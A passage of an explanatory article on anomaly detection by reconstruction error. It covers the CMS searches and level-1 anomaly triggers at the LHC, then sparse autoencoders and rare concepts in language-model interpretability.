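The physicists instead let the threshold depend on the mass $m$, so that it kept the same share $q$ of events at every mass. They trained a small network to predict this threshold by quantile regression. The standard loss for this, for an event with score $s$ and a threshold $Y(m)$, is

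$$\begin{cases}(1-q)\,\bigl(s-Y(m)\bigr) & \text{if } s > Y(m),\\ q\,\bigl(Y(m)-s\bigr) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Slightly raising the threshold lowers the loss at a rate of $1-q$ for each event above it and raises the loss at a rate of $q$ for each event below it. If a share $p$ of events lies above the threshold, the two effects balance when $(1-q)\,p = q\,(1-p)$, which means $p = q$.

A real signal could in principle raise the threshold at its own mass, which would remove some of the signal. To prevent this, the physicists set the threshold for each event using networks trained on other parts of the data, then smoothed it with a cubic curve that can't follow a narrow bump. In simulations, the spectrum of selected ordinary events kept its original shape.

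The correction compares each event only with others of the same mass. An event can still have a high error for other reasons, such as jets that contain more structure than usual.

### Tests with injected signals

The physicists measured sensitivity by adding artificial signals to simulated ordinary collisions and repeating the entire analysis, including training the detectors that learn from the search data. Three of the other four methods (CWoLa Hunting, TNT and CATHODE) use the kind of classifier Amram and colleagues describe, which compares a narrow mass range with a background estimate. The fourth, QUAK, uses simulated signals as a loose guide to what new particles might look like.

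In the two main tests, all five methods were more sensitive than an inclusive search, which uses every event regardless of how its jets look. No method was best in both tests. As expected, a version of QUAK given information about the injected signal in advance did better than all five.

Random variation in the number of background events is roughly the square root of that number. If a selection keeps a share $t$ of the signal and a share $f$ of the background, the significance of an excess therefore changes by a factor of

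$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{f}} .$$

A selection that keeps 1% of the background must keep more than 10% of the signal to be useful. For a signal in which each jet comes from two quarks, the VAE kept 12%, a gain of only 1.2, while CATHODE and QUAK each kept about half, a gain of 5. The VAE was more competitive on a signal with three-part jets, where every method kept between 20% and 40%. These figures compare the methods at a common threshold of 1% of the background, whereas the CMS search used the top 10% of VAE scores.

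The best method varied widely with the signal. The table shows by what factor the best method lowered the expected upper limit on the signal's cross-section, compared with the inclusive search, for a new particle of 3 TeV. A factor below 1 means that even the best method did worse than using all the events:

| Source of the two jets | Best method | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One quark, and one 170 GeV particle decaying to two quarks | CATHODE | 0.4 |
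| Two 25 GeV particles, each decaying to two quarks | CATHODE | 0.9 |
| Two 170 GeV particles, each decaying to two quarks | QUAK | 2.6 |
| Two 400 GeV particles, each decaying to two quarks | VAE | 4.2 |
| Two 400 GeV particles, each giving a six-part jet | VAE | 7.1 |

The score fails in these cases because the jets look like those from ordinary collisions. Ordinary collisions produce single-quark jets, and the quarks from a 25 GeV particle fly so close together that their jet looks like it came from one quark.

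The VAE's best result was on the most complex jets, which fits the bias that Finke and colleagues found by swapping the normal and anomalous jets. If a new particle produced jets simpler than ordinary ones, those jets might get low scores. The tests didn't include such a signal, so they can't show how serious this weakness is.

The factor of 7.1 also overstates the VAE's value for discovery. To set upper limits, the physicists divided the selected events into three groups by score and fitted them together. This requires knowing how a signal would be spread over the groups, which isn't possible in a search for something unknown. TNT was the most sensitive method for discovering the six-part signal, and needed a cross-section 6.4 times smaller than the inclusive search did.

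TNT itself uses reconstruction error to sort its training data, and the error can be good enough for this even when it is too crude to serve as the final score. TNT trains an autoencoder on jet images and uses one jet's error to label the other jet in the event as likely signal or as background. It then trains a classifier on these rough labels. TNT did better than CWoLa Hunting, which uses the same input variables and a similar classifier but no autoencoder. The CMS Collaboration credits the selection by error for this, although the methods also combine the two jets' scores differently.

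### No excess above three sigma

Physicists express an excess in standard deviations (sigma) of the background. By convention, three sigma counts as evidence and five as a discovery. On the real data, the largest excesses were:

| Method | Largest excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE with an added test for bottom quarks | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
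| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| TNT and CWoLa Hunting | at most 1.5 sigma | – |

These figures are local, meaning they give the significance at one mass without accounting for the other masses and selections the physicists examined. The chance of an upward fluctuation of at least 2.9 sigma is about 0.2% in a single test, but about 9% across 50 independent tests. The two versions of CATHODE agree at 2.3 TeV, but this adds little evidence because they share most of their inputs.

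The result sets upper limits on the rates of particular signals, and for most of the benchmark signals these were the first such limits. The physicists can't calculate what share of an unsimulated signal the selection would have kept, so finding no excess doesn't set a limit on such signals. A dedicated search for one of the benchmark signals had already set a stricter limit than any of the five methods did, because searching more broadly reduces sensitivity to a given signal.

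The injected signals also influenced the design of methods that never trained on them. The physicists chose the lower of the two VAE scores because the average and the maximum worked less well, and they chose inputs for CATHODE that were sensitive to more of the test signals. These methods could therefore perform worse on a truly unexpected signal. Removing a signal from QUAK's simulated examples made QUAK about 30% less sensitive to that signal, which gives an idea of how much familiarity can matter.

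Vami (2026) argues in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that an anomaly detection method is convincing only if it can find something known to be there. CMS did this with pairs of top quarks, which made up about 1% of a sample of real collisions. A classifier trained without labels picked them out with a significance roughly estimated at more than ten sigma. But the classifier learned from differences between ranges of jet mass and did not use reconstruction error, from the VAE or any other model. The evidence that the VAE can find a rare particle in these data still comes from simulated signals.

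### Choosing which collisions to keep

The search could only examine collisions that CMS had stored. Bunches of protons cross in the detector 40 million times per second, and the level-1 trigger, the first stage of selection, has about four microseconds to keep or discard each crossing. It keeps about 100,000 per second. Most triggers select collisions with specific features, such as a jet above a certain momentum, so they might discard new physics that lacks those features.

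CMS therefore added two anomaly triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA. The CMS Collaboration (2026) reports in *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* that the two triggers selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. No other level-1 trigger selected almost 740 million of these, or under a fifth, so they would have been lost without the anomaly triggers.

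AXOL1TL is a VAE trained on randomly recorded collisions. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, and the event's apparent missing momentum. Quinnan (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*, explains that the fourth version, used in 2024, ran only the encoder on the trigger's chips, which halved the network's size and response time. Without a decoder, it could not reconstruct its inputs, so the score was the sum of the squared code means, $\sum_j \mu_j^2$.

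AXOL1TL's score is one part of the VAE's code penalty, which misses different anomalies than reconstruction error does. AXOL1TL's share of the 2024 collisions is therefore not evidence that reconstruction error works as a score, even though the encoder learned its codes by training to reconstruct its inputs.

The fifth version, introduced in 2025, does use the squared reconstruction error, $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2$. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that it was more efficient than the fourth on most of the simulated signals when both selected events at the same total rate. At its usual threshold, it also caught more of the signals than a conventional trigger on the summed momentum of all jets, while selecting fewer events overall.

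The new version also adds a network that extracts features from the inputs. This network is trained with VICReg, a method that discourages features from duplicating each other. Since the score and the features changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reconstruction error. A sixth version is in development. *Unsupervised Non-Parameterized Searches for Anomalous Events at CMS Using Wasserstein Normalizing Autoencoders* proposes a normalized autoencoder as a successor and reports better detection in preliminary studies.

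### Estimating the error without reconstructing anything

CICADA works on energy measurements that have not yet been grouped into particles and jets. It treats the detector as an image of 18 × 14 cells, and its anomaly score is based on the mean squared error of a convolutional autoencoder. That network has about 300,000 parameters, too many for the trigger's chips. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, describe how a "student" network with about 10,000 parameters takes its place. The student sees the same image and learns to predict a rounded version of

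$$\log(32 \times \text{mean squared error}) .$$

The student predicts the autoencoder's error without reconstructing the image, so its score is only as good as that prediction. Ordinary collisions mostly have low errors, so the student also needs training examples with high ones. Gerlach and colleagues used simulated top-quark pairs for this. One of their smaller students predicted the scores of ordinary collisions reasonably well but those of other top-quark events poorly, probably because its training data contained too few high errors. A new kind of anomaly could cause the same problem, even if the full autoencoder would have flagged it.

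The full autoencoder had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.85 on two types of top-quark pairs. These figures are a poor guide to its performance as a trigger, because a trigger uses only very strict thresholds. AXOL1TL's standard threshold, for example, was set to accept 200 events per second, or one crossing in 200,000.

### What the triggers select

The CMS physicists checked AXOL1TL's selection by looking at events with two muons. The muons' combined mass showed clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, and the rarer, heavier Z stood out more compared with randomly recorded collisions. The trigger had no information about either particle. This confirms that it selects real physics and not just detector faults, but a trigger that simply preferred energetic events would probably also favour the Z.

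Both triggers tend to select events with many particles, a lot of energy or a lot of missing momentum, which the CMS Collaboration notes conventional triggers typically collect already. Squared error encourages this because it quadruples when every energy in an event doubles and the model reconstructs the event with the same relative accuracy. AXOL1TL's fourth version also tended to select such events, although it did not use this error, so their rarity in the training data probably contributes too.

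AXOL1TL's score also depends strongly on how many proton collisions happen in the same crossing, because each extra collision adds particles and energy. The scores shift when the accelerator's conditions change, so CMS has to monitor the triggers and retrain them from time to time.

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, propose correcting the score's bias toward energetic events the way the CMS search corrected for mass. Their threshold depends on the quantities that conventional triggers already use, so an event with low momentum is compared only with similar events. They tested this with a small autoencoder on simulated collisions containing photons and jets, allowing it to add 1,350 events per second that no other trigger had selected. The correction raised the share of such events among the anomaly trigger's selections from 83% to 95%.

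The correction greatly increased the share of low-energy photon pairs that the triggers selected, especially in events with no jets or one. It slightly lowered the share among energetic events with several jets. The simulation used more accurate measurements than a real trigger receives and included only two conventional triggers, so the gain at CMS could be quite different.

ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the collider, has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. The first stage uses a VAE trained together with a second network that evaluates the reconstructions, but only the encoder runs during data taking, as in AXOL1TL's fourth version. The second stage runs a simpler autoencoder on the events that pass. Giacalone gives current rates of 1 event per second for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, compared with targets of 500 and 10.

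Nobody has yet found a new particle in the events these triggers saved. A discovery would need a statistical excess across many events, because known processes occasionally produce almost any pattern in a single collision. The 740 million collisions that only the anomaly triggers recorded in 2024 are the natural place to look for such an excess, but the CMS Collaboration says most of the analysis needed to draw conclusions from them is still to come.

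## Rare concepts and reconstruction error inside language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers compress and rebuild these activations to find out which concepts the model is using, but rare concepts are often missing from the result. Looking for them where the reconstruction error is high assumes that rare concepts lack an entry in the compressed code, that inputs containing them therefore have high errors, and that a high error indicates a rare concept. The evidence for the first assumption is much better than for the other two.

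### From activations to concepts

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and collect the activation $x$ of each token at one layer. The SAE then computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz .$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of the code $z$. Training minimises

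$$|x-\hat{x}|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i ,$$

where the second term pushes most entries to zero. The columns of $D$ have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by using small entries and long directions.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that turns a 4,096-number activation from the language model Llama 3.1 8B into a code of 65,536 entries. A code this wide could copy any activation if all its entries could be active at once, so the bottleneck is a limit on the number of active entries. Top-k SAEs enforce this limit directly by keeping only the $k$ largest entries, for example 50, and setting the rest to zero.

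Researchers hope that entries correspond to concepts because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of when such features can still be told apart. If only a few are present at once, sparse optimisation can recover them from a layer whose width is proportional to the number present, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas a single linear map needs a width close to the square of that number.

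Real SAEs don't always work this way. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Some entries are also not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined entries active on more than 10% of tokens and found that some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track the model's uncertainty about the next token. These are real signals in the language model, but they are hardly concepts in the usual sense.

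### Common concepts gain entries first

The best-known evidence on rare concepts comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

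They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequent names almost always had an entry, and very rare ones almost never did. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of "alive" entries (those still in use after training). The largest SAE had about 12 million alive entries, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive entries to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

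Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ entries covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which matches what they observed. They can't tell from this study whether a missing concept was too rare for the SAE to learn or too rare for Sonnet itself, because both trained on similar text.

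Rare concepts that do gain an entry tend to have a less reliable one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that SAEs should find the same features every time, trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, from different random starting points. They paired up the entries of two SAEs and measured the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when two directions are identical:

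| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Training used 500 million tokens, so an entry in the rarest group would have been active only about 50 to 1,200 times. That may be too few examples to learn a precise direction, especially since gradient descent also learns rare features more slowly. Alternatively, the two SAEs may have learned different rare concepts, leaving some entries with no true counterpart. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

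Song and colleagues also tested artificial data with 800 known features, divided into ten equal groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. An SAE with 80 entries divided those entries among the groups roughly in proportion to $p^{1.4}$, where $p$ is the group's frequency. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 entries and the rarest gets one or two. If entries were allocated in proportion to frequency, these groups would get about 27 and 3.

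Adding entries to an SAE's dictionary doesn't always make the entries more trustworthy. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE entries with human labels such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They let several entries together represent one label, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into an entry for stripes and another for bellies. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matching entries switched on or off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits, so some of the extra matches probably came from entries that detected something else in the images, such as a background typical of striped birds. These SAEs were trained on image networks, and the result may not hold for language models.

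### Specialised SAEs

A concept can be missing because the training data contain too few examples of it, because the objective gives it too little weight, or because the encoder fails to find the best code. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing these causes separately. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, changed the data and the objective. To build an SAE specialised in physics, they took these steps:

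1. Start with a small seed sample, here 9,200 tokens of physics papers.
2. Search a large web corpus for related text, here 13.9 million tokens.
3. Continue training a general SAE on this text for 1,000 steps.

The paper compares several ways to search. Keyword search finds documents that share words with the seed, while dense retrieval compares numerical summaries of meaning. Another method re-ranks the results by the product of two gradients of the SAE's loss, one on the candidate and one on the seed. A positive product means a training step on the candidate should also lower the error on the seed.

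Muhamed and colleagues measured what the SAEs preserved by inserting the reconstructions into the language model and testing how well it still predicted physics text. With the same number of active entries, all the specialised SAEs did better than an SAE given the same extra training on the whole corpus. Re-ranking worked best, slightly ahead of dense retrieval alone. The specialised SAE also had entries for a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers.

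Some choices made the SAE fit the style of the seed instead of its subject. Keyword search worked fairly well on physics papers but poorly on physics written as instructions and answers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions and answers.

The change to the objective replaces the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with a "tilted" loss:

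$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right) .$$

For $t$ close to zero this is the ordinary average, and for very large $t$ it approaches the largest single loss. The gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average gives the last example 1% of the weight, but tilting with $t=1$ gives it 36%, and $t=2$ gives it 97%.

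Muhamed and colleagues report that tilting made the SAE detect more rare concepts but also made its entries less specific, which gave coarser control over the language model. Tilting also relies on the assumption that examples with a high loss are worth learning, so it would give a passage of garbled text the same extra weight as a rare concept.

In a practical test, they used SAEs specialised with plain averaging to remove gender information from a classifier that told professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 12.5% compared with general SAEs. The researchers chose which entries to remove using labelled data in which profession and gender were independent, which might not be available in practice. The approach also needs seed text, so it suits rare concepts that the user can already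 give examples of.

### Why a missing entry may not raise the error

An SAE may still reconstruct a concept well from related entries when the concept has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could describe by combining an entry for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

Suppose the missing concept adds a vector of length 2 to the activation, and two perpendicular directions in the dictionary each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Using both recovers $0.36 + 0.36 = 72\%$ of the vector's squared length, so the squared error rises by 1.12 instead of 4. But in a top-k SAE, these two directions may displace others, and the error then rises because the SAE has dropped something common.

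*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested SAEs against known concepts in sentences, such as "see" used as a verb. Some SAEs were trained in the usual way, and others with an additional loss that tied entries to the concepts. Both kinds reconstructed the activations well, but the paper reports high-quality concept entries only for the second kind. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the concepts in a text have their own entries.

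### What the error contains

If errors came mostly from missing concepts, they should be largely predictable from the activation. Suppose a concept without an entry is either absent or present with strength 3. The activation's component along the concept's direction is 0 or 3, and the concept adds 0 or 9 to the squared error, which is always three times the component. If many such concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, the total squared error is still a linear function of the activation.

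Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well linear regressions could predict an SAE's error from the activation it reconstructs, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and evaluated them on another 97,000. For most SAEs, the regressions explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the error, with lower values in the first and last few layers. They explained less of the variance in the error vector itself, between 15% and 72%.

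Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the vector "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In middle layers, adding entries to an SAE while keeping the number of active entries fixed reduced the linear error but hardly changed the nonlinear error. This suggests that the concepts a larger SAE would learn are in the linear part. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. A better search for the code lowered the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Some of the error may therefore not consist of missing concepts.

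The linear part of the error need not come from rare concepts either. A direction that an SAE has failed to learn may be active in ordinary text, as two results from Engels and colleagues suggest. Larger SAEs had their highest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, even though larger SAEs should have entries for rarer concepts. Except in the first few layers, the token's identity and the language model's own loss were both much worse predictors of the error's size than the full activation. The error therefore does not simply measure how rare a word is or how poorly the model predicts the text.

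Zipf's law gives another reason for caution, because concepts that are rare one by one can be common taken together. Suppose each token expresses one of a billion concepts, with frequencies that follow the law exactly, and an SAE has entries for the 12 million most common. The share of tokens whose concept has no entry is then about

$$\frac{\ln(10^9) - \ln(1.2\times 10^7)}{\ln(10^9)+0.58} \approx 0.21 .$$

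Even if every missing concept caused a high error, the error would be high on a fifth of all tokens, which is far too often for a useful alarm. The figures are invented, but any long tail of concepts has this effect to some degree.

### How much the error matters to the language model

A small reconstruction error can change what a language model predicts. Gurnee tested this in 2024 by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. For comparison, he shifted the original activations by the same distance in random directions. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random shifts did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. He called the errors pathological. He also looked at the tokens with the largest gaps and found no correlation with how common the token was.

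The comparison with random directions was unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is less sensitive to movements in directions it rarely uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated artificial activations with the same means and covariances as real ones, then moved real activations along the difference between two artificial ones. Against this baseline, the effect of SAE errors was generally no longer unusual, although the result varied considerably between layers.

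Reconstruction errors can still harm a language model's performance. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that inserting reconstructions into a language model can degrade it to the level of one trained with only 10% of the computation. Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear error both add to this damage roughly in proportion to their size. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing the error terms from a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B destroyed the model's performance on that task. Subject–verb agreement is very common in language, so the information in the error is not limited to rare concepts.

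### Errors on unfamiliar text

Suresh and colleagues ran the most direct test on unusual text. They trained a small language model from scratch on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos, so the altered text was certain to be out of distribution. Such text is hard to find for models trained on much of the internet. The model read text letter by letter, so a typo couldn't change how a word was split into tokens.

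The number of different SAE entries active over a story rose steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was almost 30% higher when every word had a typo. This resembles a coder that uses longer descriptions for improbable inputs. Suresh and colleagues deliberately avoided top-k SAEs, which would have kept the number of active entries per token fixed. They combine both signals in one score:

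$$F(x) = \frac{|x-\hat{x}|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} .$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which entry $i$ is active. An entry active on half the examples adds nothing, one active on 1% adds 4.6 per unit of strength, and one active on 0.01% adds 9.2.

Suresh and colleagues say that unusual inputs often have larger errors too, but their main results use the combined score or the number of active entries, so they don't show how well the error works alone. The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were doubled and the SAE retrained to match, the first term would stay the same but the second would double.

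They found a similar rise in active entries in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. Llama processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, so a misspelled word may be split into more tokens, and this alone could activate more entries. Typos also often occur in words for common concepts, so even a perfect typo detector would not necessarily find rare concepts.

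Other studies compare SAEs on different kinds of text, but mostly through averages. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on one dataset and measures their reconstructions on others. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) evaluates an SAE for Llama 3 8B across a range of languages by the "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{zero}}} .$$

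The three terms are the language model's prediction loss with the reconstructions, with all activations set to zero, and with the original activations. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports high values both on text like the SAEs' training data and on Wikipedia articles, a different kind of text.

The loss recovered can be high even when the model's predictions change considerably. If the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.3, the loss recovered is 97%, yet the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 26%. An average over a dataset also can't show whether individual unusual passages stand out. A stricter test would compare how often tokens with the highest errors and tokens with ordinary errors express a concept without an entry.

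Reconstruction error may be a better anomaly signal in a model less flexible than an SAE. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations with a mixture of many clusters, each with its own few directions of variation. An activation from a rare or unseen region may fit none of the clusters and so have a high error. The paper lists this as a limitation, although it would help an anomaly detector. SAEs had lower errors than this model in every setting the paper tested, because they can use a different combination of directions for each input.

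### Scoring the code instead

SAID, a detector for image classifiers, scores an image using its SAE codes instead of its reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train top-k SAEs on several layers of a fixed classifier and store the average code of every image class at each layer. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity at each layer between the image's code and the average code of the class the classifier predicts. The score is the mean similarity over the layers, and a low score marks the image as unusual.

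Comparing an input's SAE activations with those typical of its class can catch inputs that the SAE reconstructs perfectly. Suppose images of one class typically activate entries A and B equally, and a new image assigned to that class activates B and C equally. The decoder has directions for all three entries, so the reconstruction error may be zero, but the cosine similarity between the new image's activations and the typical ones is only 0.5.

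Karmacharya and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared SAID with seven other detectors that don't retrain the classifier. These are some of the AUROCs for images of unfamiliar things, with the best of the seven in each case:

| Unusual images | SAID, transformer | Best other | SAID, convolutional | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
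| SSB-Hard (categories similar to the known ones) | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.725 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

SAID's advantage is clear only on the transformer, and even there the similar categories are hard to detect. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, it misses 26% of the unusual ones on average. On every dataset, using several layers worked better than using only the last one, because textures and corrupted images stand out more in earlier layers.

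SAID uses the decoder only during training, so these results don't show whether reconstruction error would have worked better or worse on the same images. Applying the method to text would require something to replace the image classes, since a language model doesn't sort its inputs into a fixed list of categories. Average codes for different subjects or languages might work, but a passage on a rare subject would then look unusual even if the SAE had an entry for every concept in it.
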